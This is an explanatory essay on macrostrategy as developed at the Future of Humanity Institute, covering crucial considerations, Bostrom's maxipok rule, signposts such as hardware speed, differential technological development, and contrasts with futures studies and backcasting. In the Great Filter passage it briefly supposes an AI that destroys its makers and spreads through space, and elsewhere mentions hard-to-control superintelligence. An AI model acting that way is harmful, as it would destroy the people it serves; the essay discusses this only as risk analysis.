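# How macrostrategy differs from futures studies, forecasting, grand strategy and policy analysis

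## What the Future of Humanity Institute meant by macrostrategy

Macrostrategy is the study of how people's actions now affect humanity's very long-run future. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it, was asked in a 2017 interview what someone should invest in if they cared about people living 100,000 years from now (Solman, 2017, *How do we invest in the future of humanity?*). Bostrom replied that his institute was still trying to figure that out. He described the question of macrostrategy as how anyone can trace the links between actions today and outcomes that "stretch out indefinitely into the future".

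The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) operated at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), records two definitions of macrostrategy. Bostrom's concerns how "long-term outcomes for humanity may be connected to present-day actions". Sandberg's is the investigation of which "crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future, wording the institute also used on its Macrostrategy Research Group page. Bostrom's definition is broader because it includes any link between the present and the far future, even one nobody could act on, while Sandberg's covers only the search for a certain kind of argument.

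Sandberg remarks that the institute began using the word "macrostrategy" only in its later years, although the idea had been there from the start. The work assumed that researchers can study such distant outcomes with some rigour and that the results can help someone make decisions. One of the institute's long-term concerns, according to Sandberg, was finding out how far these assumptions hold.

Several older fields also look ahead. Futures studies describes possible, likely or desirable futures. Technology foresight uses organised consultation about future technology, usually with government backing, to guide research priorities. Forecasters assign probabilities to events whose outcomes will later be known, so that anyone can score the forecasts. Grand strategy is a state's overall plan for using its military and other means to pursue its highest long-term ends. Policy analysts compare the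 options open to a client, often a government department, and advise on which to choose.

### The basic concepts

A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than merely adjust it. Bostrom (2014) illustrated the idea in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to a conference in Oxford. A walker in a forest has a map and a compass, and is working out which exact bearing to take and how much water to pour away to lighten her load. She then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle may have turned by any amount, so her readings are worthless, however careful. Sandberg adds the cases of a traveller who has been holding the map upside down and a person who has overlooked the moral importance of some large group of beings. The second is a mistake about ethics, which better factual information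 would not have corrected.

Bostrom gave a stricter definition for listeners who wanted to do as much good as possible. In this version, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One of his examples was voting, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose a single vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, and the better candidate would leave each of sixty million people £10 better off. The total gain would be £600 million, so the expected value of the vote is £60, enough to justify a walk to the polling station. Now suppose the voter learns that her judgment of candidates is no better than a coin toss. She is as likely to cause the loss as the gain, so the expected value falls to zero. This is a crucial consideration,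 whereas learning that the chance was really one in twelve million would be an ordinary one, because it would only reduce the expected value to £50.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a future in which humanity survived and acquired immense powers but never managed to use them for anything good. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not be one if humanity fully recovered. The concept matters to macrostrategy because it makes Bostrom's opening question slightly easier to answer. Extinction is permanent, so an action that makes it less likely has at least one predictable effect on the year one million. Other effects seem impossible to trace that far, because small changes can have arbitrarily large consequences, as Bostrom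 told Solman, and economists struggle to predict the economy even two years ahead.

The remaining terms concern interventions, meaning anything an actor could do, fund, hasten or hinder to change what happens. The sign of something is whether more or less of it is desirable, regardless of how much it matters or how easily anyone can change it. For example, Bostrom guessed in 2014 that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because he feared that faster hardware would bring powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before people had prepared for it. He could make this judgment of sign without assuming that he had any influence over chip makers.

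Leverage is how much difference a given amount of effort makes. Bostrom gave Solman the example of nuclear disarmament. A nuclear war would be terrible, but large states with big stockpiles and strong incentives stand in the way of disarmament. Many people have also worked on it for decades, so one more campaigner adds little. Another researcher or another million dollars may make more difference on a danger that few people have studied.

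An intervention's priority is its rank among those that the same effort could go to. An intervention can have a favourable sign and still be a low priority, as FHI's work on human enhancement shows. The institute's first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of enhancement, particularly drugs and other means of improving people's thinking. Sandberg writes that FHI let this work wind down from about 2010 because its likely impact in the coming years looked minor beside that of global catastrophes and AI. Yet in 2014 Bostrom still guessed that faster progress in biological cognitive enhancement would be good.

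### From prediction to choosing what to do

Bostrom had started out with a different aim. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), an essay from his time at the London School of Economics, proposed "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He argued that fast-moving technology raised factual questions too broad for any one specialist, and that scientists ignored these questions or left them to politicians and the popular press. He wanted polymaths with a sound grasp of the basic principles of every relevant science to take them on. He thought philosophers could make good polymaths because they are free to take up new subjects and trained to clarify concepts. Some old philosophical problems also have consequences for what will happen.

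His first example was the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed. It can be explained with two urns that look the same, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone draws a ball from the left urn and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so odds that began even are now 100,000 to 1 that the left urn is the small one. In the doomsday argument, human beings take the place of the balls and are numbered in order of birth. Someone alive in 1997 was roughly number sixty billion. A number that low is much more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will. Carter and Leslie concluded that the human race is likely to end sooner than one would otherwise have thought.

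Bostrom was not sure the argument worked. He had once believed he could explain its flaw, but by 1997 he was less certain. Either way, its conclusion is a probability about what will happen and contains no advice. The same is largely true of his other long example, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any trace of alien civilisations, which he used to ask whether civilisations like ours tend to destroy themselves. In another early paper, he tried to estimate when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. Sandberg gives the answer as between 2004 and 2024.

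The 1997 essay does contain a hint of the later programme. Bostrom wanted his polymaths to understand what the facts of science mean for "the ultimate goals of our society or our species". He then set the goals aside, guessing that people would need mostly the same understanding whichever long-term goals they adopted. This fits badly with his 2014 list of likely sources of crucial considerations, which included difficulties in understanding the goal itself. Judging whether to hurry a technology, unlike forecasting when it will arrive, requires considering what people want from it.

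Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which Sandberg treats as the foundation of macrostrategy, came out in 2003, two years before the institute opened. Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximise the total welfare of everyone who will ever live should put safety before speed in settling the stars. The universe holds a vast stock of energy and matter that could support good lives, and much of it is running down unused. A delay in settlement therefore loses some welfare, but only a small part of the total, while a catastrophe that stops humanity from ever settling the stars loses nearly all of it. The argument assumes that people could one day settle other star systems, which is a loose sort of prediction, but it can rank safety above speed without giving a date.

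FHI chose its topics by a similar logic. In its first progress report, of April 2006, it announced an "opportunistic research agenda" of questions that were open to analysis and where new insight would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. The Oxford Martin School, which hosted FHI, encouraged this approach by expecting its researchers to answer the "so what?" question and show how their work could change anything.

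Sandberg has also collected the mission statements from the institute's website. The stated aim shifted over time, though he thinks the goals stayed fairly clear throughout. In 2005 the aim was to become humanity's best effort at "understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2016 it was to shed light on crucial considerations, with a preference for questions that were important, unduly neglected and possible to make some progress on. In 2017 it was to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". Staff at a 2011 strategy meeting described FHI as primarily about improving the future, and three years later they wondered whether to add "understanding" to that description. In the early years, the researchers also sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

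Bostrom gave a lecture titled "Macrostrategy" at the Bank of England on 11 April 2016. According to the abstract in the Bank of England's *One Bank Flagship Seminar by Professor Nick Bostrom* (2016), he discussed the difficulties of trying to maximise the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions. These difficulties are greatest for a person whose aims are altruistic and "time-neutral", meaning that a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives. The abstract concerns someone deciding how to act, whereas the polymath of 1997 wanted to know what would happen.

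### Sign and priority as the object

These writings suggest that macrostrategy is distinct because its proper subject is whether interventions do good or harm on balance and which should take priority, rather than predictions of a single value or date, such as the year a technology will arrive.

The best support comes from the 2014 talk, where Bostrom said that when one is thinking at a very general level, it becomes valuable to determine the sign of basic parameters, "maybe even where we are not sure how we could affect them". He was willing to leave the question of leverage for later. He raises the same concern on his website when explaining his interest in our "macrostrategic situation". People who do not understand it can still work hard to make a difference, he writes, but they cannot tell whether the difference will be positive or negative. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's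 summary of the last chapter of his 2014 book on AI far more capable than people, describes a crucial consideration as an idea that might reverse the sign of an important intervention. The idea of priority comes from the interview with Solman, in which Bostrom said that one has to ask both how big a problem is and how much difference one can make to it on the margin.

This is an interpretation, however, because Bostrom doesn't say outright in any of those passages that macrostrategy is about signs and priorities and leaves point predictions to others. The remark on his website comes closest, but it explains why he cares about the subject rather than defining it. The abstract of the 2016 lecture doesn't settle the matter either. Prediction is evidently part of macrostrategy, since expected value requires probabilities and the abstract also mentions "predictability horizons", presumably the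 limits of how far ahead anyone can see. London Speaker Bureau's *Nick Bostrom*, which advertises a talk with the same title, also includes the question of whether some levers have "astronomically large and predictable effects".

Bostrom (2009) had defended prediction in *The Future of Humanity* against Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had written that preparing for the future requires a base of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom answered that each of these depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and somebody has to foresee which institutions will be resilient. He wanted people to have more accurate beliefs about the future, including conditional ones of the form "if x is done, y will result". He also argued that the distant future is not always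 harder to foresee than the near future. For example, we may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but be quite certain that she will have arrived after five hours.

So Bostrom does not hold the strong form of the view, that macrostrategy can do without prediction. His writings fit a weaker form much better, in which macrostrategists make predictions, often rough or conditional ones, to judge signs and priorities. Whether a sign can ever be known without a prediction is a further question. FHI's own work also combines prediction with other aims. Its researchers pioneered surveys asking experts when AI would reach various levels. Sandberg concludes that the experts agreed on little and that there is good reason to doubt their accuracy as forecasters, but he still thinks such surveys are useful evidence of what people in the field believe and value.

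### The word in 2026

People kept using the word after the institute closed. Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded, and has been there since 2024, according to his *CV*. Forethought, a small group whose founders include the philosopher Will MacAskill, started in mid-2024 and introduced itself on the EA Forum in March 2025 as an "AI macrostrategy research group". (The forum is for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good.) Forethought's founders name FHI as an inspiration. Much earlier work focused on avoiding existential catastrophe, but they suspect that reaching a nearly ideal future, rather than a merely tolerable one, may matter even more.

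Outside these groups, people use the word loosely. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Macrostrategy research*, applies it to a "loosely connected set of efforts" and regrets that there is no single agreed term. It guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. Many of the organisations it lists do not call their work macrostrategy, and much of the work in this area used to be called global priorities research. The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry likewise places the subject close to the "foundational" side of global priorities research, at a more abstract level than the usual comparison of causes.

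80,000 Hours also counts *AI 2027* as macrostrategy. It is a scenario of how the development of human-level AI might go, written by the AI Futures Project, a group that tries to forecast the field. Such work is much closer to Bostrom's work in 1997 than to his work in 2014. Anyone who holds that macrostrategy is about judging signs and priorities has to treat such scenarios as material for those judgments or use the word more narrowly than many people now do.

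## How to judge whether more or less of something is wanted

The 2014 talk in which Bostrom described the walker with the broken compass also contains a procedure for judging signs. He called the talk a work in progress and did not number the steps, but they run roughly in this order:

1. Fix a standard of value.
2. Replace it with a proxy that people can actually apply.
3. For the very long run, adopt the rule "maximise the probability of an OK outcome".
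4. Choose signposts, which are quantities whose sign people can judge with some confidence and which particular actions visibly raise or lower.
5. Judge the sign of each signpost, ignoring leverage.
6. Bring leverage back in to rank interventions.

Longer versions of several of the arguments are in chapters 14 and 15 of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), his book on superhuman AI.

### From a standard of value to a rule of thumb

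In the talk, Bostrom mostly assumed utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total welfare. In *Superintelligence* he compares two standards. The impersonal standard counts everyone equally, whenever they live, and treats the creation of happy new lives as a gain. The person-affecting standard counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever one decides. The two standards can give opposite answers about whether more of something is wanted, as they do for computer hardware. Calling something good "for humanity" therefore doesn't settle whether more of it is wanted unless the analyst says which people count.

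Nobody can work out the total welfare of the next billion years separately for each action. Bostrom compares the problem to chess. An ideal player would follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, but there are far too many. A chess program instead looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a score, such as:

score = (c₁ × material) + (c₂ × mobility) + (c₃ × king safety) + (c₄ × control of the centre)

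Material is the value of the pieces still on the board, with a pawn worth one point and a queen perhaps eleven. The c's are weights set by expert players or machine learning. Positions that score well tend to lead to wins, although a high score is not itself a win. Economists do something similar when they judge a policy by a weighted sum of national income, employment, equality and the state of the environment.

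A proxy misleads when the calculation stops before an important consequence. A chess program that stops calculating just after its queen captures a pawn will record a gain, even if the opponent's next move takes the queen. Someone who counts a technology's medical benefits, but not the weapons that the same knowledge makes possible, makes a similar mistake.

Bostrom's proxy for the very long run is a rule he calls maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. On his slides, he writes the rule as choosing the action that minimises P(existential catastrophe | action).

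His reason is that humanity's present condition is unlikely to last. Wealth and technology can fluctuate within their current range for a while, but the longer the period, the more likely they are to leave it. They may fall so low that people die out, which is permanent, or rise until people settle space, and he thinks such a civilisation would probably keep going. He had argued in 2003 that nearly all the value at stake lies on that upward path. If so, the most important thing is to get onto it.

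Maxipok agrees with expected value when the available actions change only the probability of catastrophe. Let p be that probability, V the value of an OK outcome and C the value of a catastrophe. Expected value is then (1 − p)V + pC, so if V and C are fixed, the action with the lowest p has the highest expected value. The two rules can disagree when actions also change V. Suppose C is zero, and one action offers a 90% chance of a future worth 100 while another offers an 80% chance of a future worth 150. The first is better under maxipok, but the second has the higher expected value, 120 compared with 90.

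Bostrom accepts exceptions. Some actions might improve civilisation's course without affecting whether it survives, and it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid something much worse than extinction, such as "some hell scenario". He therefore calls maxipok a rule of thumb and denies that it is a valid moral principle. Forethought's founders, who are interested in nearly ideal futures, have a reason to use it sparingly because they think V varies a great deal.

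People can also misuse the rule by looking only at the next few years, even though it covers all the existential risk that humanity will ever face. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could burn just enough fuel to hover, which would keep it up for longer, but it will be safe only if it burns enough to reach space. Similarly, a policy that minimises risk over the coming decade may keep humanity safe for a while without bringing it closer to lasting safety.

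### Choosing signposts

Maxipok is still too abstract for most decisions. Someone considering a grant for brain research can't look up the probability of existential catastrophe with and without the grant. Bostrom therefore wants signposts, and he gives two examples of bad ones.

"Maximise expected value" is a bad signpost because it gives no direction. More expected value is better by definition, but the grant-maker who adopts this goal knows no more about brain research than she did before. "Maximise the number of people in this room" has the opposite fault. Anyone can count the people and think of ways to bring in more, but it is very hard to find a strong reason to believe that a fuller room makes the world better. A good signpost is a compromise between giving clear direction and being certain that more is better.

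Broad categories often make poor signposts because more of one part may be good and more of another bad. *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), a grant-making organisation's notes, records Bostrom's view that medical technology and human enhancement would probably reduce existential risk, while gene synthesis and basic work on engineering bacteria would probably increase it. It is therefore not useful to class "more bioengineering" as good or bad. Narrower categories are also imperfect, because money for a safe subfield might lead other funders to move theirs to a dangerous one nearby.

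### The signs Bostrom gave in 2014

The next step is to ask, as Bostrom did, whether we would want more of each thing "if we could get it for free". In *Superintelligence*, he gives two reasons to judge the sign of something (whether more or less of it is wanted) even when nobody can yet influence it. Someone may later find a way to influence it, or its sign may turn out to match that of something easier to change. How much we can influence something should not decide its sign. People make this mistake when they argue that there can be nothing wrong with hurrying a technology because it will arrive anyway.

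The table combines the answers on Bostrom's slides, under the heading "Some (very) tentative signposts", with what he said aloud about them.

| Signpost | More or faster? | Confidence as he stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | No | Best guess, not "a knockdown argument" |
| Whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer) | No (?) | A guess, "even more uncertain"; his colleagues held many different views |
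| Biological cognitive enhancement | Yes | Best guess |
| Artificial intelligence | No | "Probably" a little slower than it would otherwise be |
| Lead of the front-running AI project | Yes | Best guess |
| Solutions to the control problem (how to make a superintelligent AI do what people want) | Yes | He thought so, and added no caveat |
| Effective altruism movement | Yes | Very good in many ways, "robustly good" |
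| International peace and cooperation | Yes | "Looks good" |
| Synthetic biology | No (?) | Looked bad, but he had thought about it less carefully |
| Nanotechnology | No | Looked bad |
| Economic growth | ? | Very difficult to tell |
| Prevention of small and medium-scale catastrophes | ? | Looked good, he said, then called the sign very difficult to know |

He hesitated over the last entry because a small disaster might lead people to adopt safeguards that later prevent a larger one. A medium-sized disaster might destroy civilisation, and it is unclear whether a civilisation that recovered afterwards would be more careful.

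We can be most confident about things that are good almost by definition. Few people would doubt that we want more "solutions to the control problem" or "international peace", but it's hard to tell which actions bring them about. Hardware is easy to measure, but whether we want more of it is much more open to dispute. To show how far such doubts can reach, Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The list's main effect on the world may be to speed up AI slightly, in which case the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation.

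### Should computer hardware progress faster or slower?

Bostrom's first reason for wanting slower progress is that faster computers make AI easier to build, so it will probably arrive sooner. That leaves less time to work on the control problem and, he adds in *Superintelligence*, for civilisation to mature.

His second reason is that programmers with limited computing power have to understand what they are doing. With enormous computing power, they may succeed by brute force, for example with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, discard the worst and vary the rest. The resulting AI may be harder to control because its makers don't fully understand its design.

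The book also argues that faster hardware progress could speed up the transition. If hardware improves quickly and programmers discover the right method for building AI only later, computers will by then be much more powerful than the method requires. Bostrom calls this surplus a hardware overhang. The AI could then improve very fast, leaving people less opportunity to respond. Restricting its access to processors would also be less effective because it would need fewer of them. Small projects could compete more easily with large ones, which would be bad if large projects are more likely to solve the control problem. Bostrom is unsure whether they are, noting that an exceptional small project might have the better chance if the problem is extremely hard and small projects vary more in ability.

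One advantage of a fast transition is that it is more likely to lead to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the top level. A singleton could prevent wars and arms races afterwards.

The main argument for faster hardware is that superintelligence might end other existential risks. To weigh this, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, like the risk to a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet. A step risk comes from a transition, such as crossing a minefield, and depends mostly on preparation. Running across twice as fast does not halve the danger. Delaying AI exposes humanity to more state risk from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, but it may reduce the step risk from AI.

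Bostrom gives a rough formula for this trade-off in a note. Another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of the AI transition by more than x + y percentage points. Here x is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which someone marks down a future benefit against a present one, and y is the yearly existential risk, in per cent, from everything except AI. For someone who values present and future benefits equally, x is zero. If y were 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, that person would find a year's delay worthwhile whenever it reduced the transition risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

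So the disagreement depends largely on y, which Bostrom thought was low. He wrote that an existential catastrophe within a decade or so would be very unlikely if technology stayed at its current level. He also pointed out that speeding up AI averts dangers from other new technologies only if it changes the order of events. Faster chips would have to bring superintelligence before some dangerous advance in, say, nanotechnology that would otherwise have come first. If they sped up both equally, they would not avert that danger.

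Hardware also has indirect benefits. Cheap personal computers made possible the internet, which helps people find and discuss ideas about these risks. But Bostrom thought existing hardware was good enough for many such uses.

He concludes that faster hardware progress appears undesirable on the impersonal standard, though he would change his mind if other existential risks, or failures of coordination after the arrival of AI, proved extremely large. On the person-affecting standard, he concludes the opposite. If 1% of the people now alive die each year, bringing the AI transition forward by a year would let another 1% live to see it. Superintelligence could probably extend the survivors' lives indefinitely if the transition goes well, so the earlier date might be worth raising the risk of extinction from 20% to 21%. On the impersonal standard, it would be far from worth it, because an extra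 percentage point of extinction risk removes 1% of the expected value of the future that survival would bring, while a year's delay removes almost none.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 27*, a post for the book's reading group, reported two counter-arguments from Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom's conclusion was probably right but doubted some of the reasoning. The first concerns the absence of visible alien civilisations, which had interested Bostrom in 1997. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a civilisation spreading across space. At least one step between the formation of a star and such a civilisation must therefore be very difficult. This step is often called the Great Filter. If it is still ahead of us, humanity will probably fail at it, and some ways of reasoning from our own existence suggest that it is ahead. AI is a poor candidate for the filter,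 because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would be as visible as they would have been. Amodei inferred that dangers other than AI deserve more weight, especially those that come before it. In Bostrom's formula, this means y may be much larger than he assumed.

This is an argument about the right number, but it relies on a disputed kind of reasoning and leaves the danger unspecified. Readers of Grace's post replied that an AI might destroy civilisation without going on to colonise the universe, and that the difficult step might be the origin of cellular life, which has already happened. Even if Amodei is right about y, faster hardware would help only if AI arrived before the unknown danger and could deal with it. If the danger comes from technology, faster hardware might bring it sooner too.

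Amodei also objected to the claim that hardware is already good enough. People in the 1800s probably felt that they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s that they had plenty of computing power. Past benefits were hard to predict, so it is hard to be sure that few benefits remain. This weakens Bostrom's reply to one argument for faster hardware, but it doesn't show that the remaining benefits would reduce existential risk more than an earlier AI would increase it.

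Grace also warned about brittle arguments, since the chapter has so many detailed lines of reasoning. The number of arguments on each side is a poor guide. The points about time, skill and overhang all assume that superintelligent AI is very dangerous and hard to control, so anyone who rejects that assumption should discount all of them.

### Which technology should come first

Slowing hardware progress while speeding up work on the control problem would be an example of differential technological development. Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). In its later form, the principle is to slow harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that lower the risks from nature or other technologies.

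Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that they almost never make this objection when a government proposes to increase their funding. He is willing to suppose that continued research will eventually give people every important capability that technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box, which fills up however one pours, although the way one pours determines where the sand piles up first. Policy can still affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then.

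Bostrom's example of a preferred order is developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little about the risks of superintelligence. Suppose the risk from nanotechnology is 5%, the risk from superintelligence is 20%, and a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving it and then faces the 20% risk from superintelligence, so the total is 5% + (95% × 20%) = 24%.

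This result depends on superintelligence being equally risky whenever it arrives. If the extra time reduced its risk to 10%, the total with nanotechnology first would be only 14.5%. Bostrom also mentions that coping with an easier challenge might teach humanity to handle a harder one. A bad analysis of which technology should come first treats the risks as fixed when they depend on how long people have had to prepare.

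It may also overlook what Bostrom calls technology couplings, where work on one technology tends to produce another. For example, research towards whole brain emulation might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some features of the brain without copying a person's motives. Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI especially unsafe, while an emulation might seem safer than other kinds of AI because it could inherit human motives. Even a successful emulation would be followed by a second transition, to more powerful AI. These complications help explain the question mark in his list.

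Cognitive enhancement shows that relative speeds matter more than speed in general. Smarter people would probably build AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. But if everything sped up equally, the same amount of safety work would get done in fewer years. Bostrom wanted more enhancement because he thinks it would help the control problem more than AI development, since the control problem depends more on insight and less on trial and error. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's arguments, uses the same principle of differential development to support both the case for slowing enhancement and the case against, and the principle doesn't determine which effect is larger.

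Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) makes a broader objection. People often summarise the principle as favouring defensive technologies over offensive ones, but well-informed people disagree about which are which. A missile shield looks defensive, for example, yet it might make a country more willing to strike first by reducing its fear of retaliation. Nielsen also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper, which listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could reduce other risks. By 2014 Bostrom wanted AI to arrive more slowly. The principle was almost the same in both years, so it can't have determined whether AI should be sped up or slowed down. A funder has to make that judgement about each technology before applying the principle.

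### From signs to priorities

Deciding where effort should go requires judging how large each effect is, as well as whether it is good or bad. In the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Bostrom considered adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development. He thought the combined effect would be substantially good, even if faster AI development is bad, because the safety field was so much smaller. To use invented figures, if 100 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, the newcomers would double the safety field and enlarge the development field by 1%. Someone who considered only whether each change was good or bad might conclude that the two cancel out.

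In chapter 15 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having it sooner. A mathematician who solves a famous problem adds little if someone else would soon have solved it and nobody urgently needed the answer. Bostrom therefore looks for problems that people need to solve before superintelligence arrives, and applies two tests to them.

Bostrom's first test is whether solving a problem has robustly positive value, meaning that it would help across a wide range of scenarios. Some technical problems in AI fail this test because solving them would speed up AI more than it would improve safety. He also wants methods that are acceptable on many moral views. His second test is elasticity, or how much progress extra effort would bring. Encouraging kindness easily passes the first test but probably fails the second, because nobody knows how one more unit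 of effort would make people much kinder. Bostrom thought two broad aims passed both tests: strategic analysis, by which he meant the search for crucial considerations, and building up a group of capable people and donors who take the future seriously.

The first test can conflict with maximising expected value. Suppose one project does 10 units of good in every scenario, while another does 60 units of good in half of them and 30 units of harm in the rest. The test favours the first project, even though the second averages 15. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 29* suspected ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that most decision theorists consider a mistake. The same reader suggested in the test's defence that if people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, the risky project's true average may be lower than it looks. If the 60 were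 really 40, the average would be 5, and the safer project would be better. This defence is plausible, but Bostrom did not make it in the chapter.

Hardware does badly on both tests. Whether faster progress in hardware is good or bad depends on the moral standard, and outsiders can do little to slow it because large commercial interests already drive progress in chips. Bostrom advised that people trying to improve the conditions for the arrival of superintelligence should probably work on something else.

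## Futures studies and technology foresight: describing possible futures and choosing research to fund

Bostrom's procedure starts from a standard of value and ends with a list of things to speed up or slow down. People in futures studies usually start by describing several futures, and often let a client or community decide how to respond. Inayatullah (2013), in *Futures Studies*, defines the field as the systematic study of "possible, probable and preferable futures", including the worldviews and myths behind each one.

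The American futurist Roy Amara set out this division in 1981, and the sociologist Wendell Bell later adopted it. Possible futures are those people can form some picture of, probable futures are the likely ones, and preferable futures are those people ought to choose. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) explain in *Consolidating backcasting* that in Amara's scheme every probable future is possible, but a preferable one may be improbable or even impossible.

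Judging whether a development is good or bad means judging which futures are preferable. Anyone who wants slower progress in computer hardware, for example, is claiming that a world with slower progress would be preferable. Tiberius (2011), in *Path Dependence, Path Breaking, and Path Creation*, adds "preventable" futures to the usual three, and Bostrom's maxipok rule is almost entirely about preventable futures.

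*Scenario types and techniques* (Lena Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) starts from Amara's scheme but classifies scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative) or how to reach a particular target (normative). Each category contains two types, which FoAM, a network of arts and research groups, lists in its notes on scenario building. The hardware examples in the table are invented.

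| Category | Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the likely development continues? | How much will computing cost in 2040? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a certain event occurs? | How much will it cost if a war closes the largest chip factories? |
| Explorative | External | What can happen that the user doesn't control? | What range of computing costs should a hospital prepare for? |
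| Explorative | Strategic | What can happen if the user acts in a certain way? | What might follow if a government doubled its chip subsidies? |
| Normative | Preserving | How can the user reach a target within present structures? | How can data centres halve their energy use with better versions of today's chips? |
| Normative | Transforming | How can the user reach a target that present structures block? | How could a country meet its computing needs without large data centres? |

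The strategic type comes closest to macrostrategy because it connects an action to its consequences. The normative types are less similar to macrostrategy than their name suggests. Kishita and colleagues point out that a normative scenario shows how to fulfil a goal without judging the goal's value, while calling a future preferable requires such a judgment. For example, a careful analyst could write a normative scenario for making chips a thousand times faster by 2050 without considering whether anyone should want faster chips.

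### Four futures from two uncertainties

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, call scenarios the "stock-in-trade of futures studies" and found 23 variations on eight kinds of technique. One of the best known is the two-axis exercise, or 2×2 matrix. Suppose a national health service is deciding whether to build its own data centre. The exercise might go like this:

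1. The planners state the decision and choose a date, say 2040.
2. They list everything that could affect the outcome, such as the price of computing, energy costs, privacy law, trade disputes and the ageing of the population.
3. They set aside the things they are fairly sure of. The population will age in every scenario.
4. From the rest, they pick two that matter a great deal, are very uncertain and don't depend much on each other. Here these might be how fast computing gets cheaper and whether countries trade chips freely.
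5. They draw the two as crossing axes, which gives four futures, and write a story of how each one came about.
6. They check how the data centre would fare in each future and look for ways to improve the plan.
7. They choose early signs that would reveal which future is approaching, such as new export bans.

Scenario planners often call these early signs "signposts", a different use of the word from Bostrom's.

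In this exercise, progress in hardware is an axis. The planners treat it as outside the health service's control, and they want a plan that can cope with either end. It isn't their job to work out which end would be better for the world.

Many such exercises also deliberately leave out probabilities so that people take all four futures seriously. This makes it hard to judge from the scenarios whether the plan is good. Suppose the data centre would be worth 10 in three of the futures and would lose 60 in the fourth. If all four are equally likely, its expected value is −7.5. If the fourth has only a 5% chance, the expected value is 6.5. It is useful for the planners to learn where the plan is fragile, but whether to build depends on the fourth future's probability, which they chose not to estimate. Bostrom's test of robustly positive value has a similar weakness when nobody weighs the scenarios.

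The choice of axes also limits what the planners can discover. A crucial consideration is often something nobody thought to list, and an exercise about chip prices and trade will rarely reveal a third factor that makes both irrelevant.

### Working back from a wanted future

Backcasting starts with a future people want and works backwards to the present. According to Kishita and colleagues, it grew out of energy studies in the 1970s. Amory Lovins wrote of "backward-looking analysis" in 1977, and John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. Researchers later applied it to sustainable development more widely, and from the early 1990s groups in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to involve citizens and other interested parties.

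Mattias Höjer's version, one of several, has four steps. For example, a city might want to cut its transport emissions by 90% in thirty years. The analysts first set the goal precisely. They then check whether the city could reach it through ordinary measures, such as cleaner buses. If it could, they stop, because ordinary planning will do. Otherwise, they construct images of the city after the goal has been met. One image might have very little commuting, and another dense housing around railway stations. Most of the work goes into this step, which often requires detailed studies of a few critical areas. Finally, the analysts look for paths from the present to each image.

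In Jaco Quist's version of backcasting, analysts work out what has to change, how, and who must do it, and the last step is to put the results into practice. In Robinson's, they list the variables they take as given and analyse the scenario's impacts. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns officials that people can be too optimistic even when working backwards, and that the method doesn't encourage divergent thinking. It advises them to explore a range of futures first, so that the one they want isn't just today's world projected forward.

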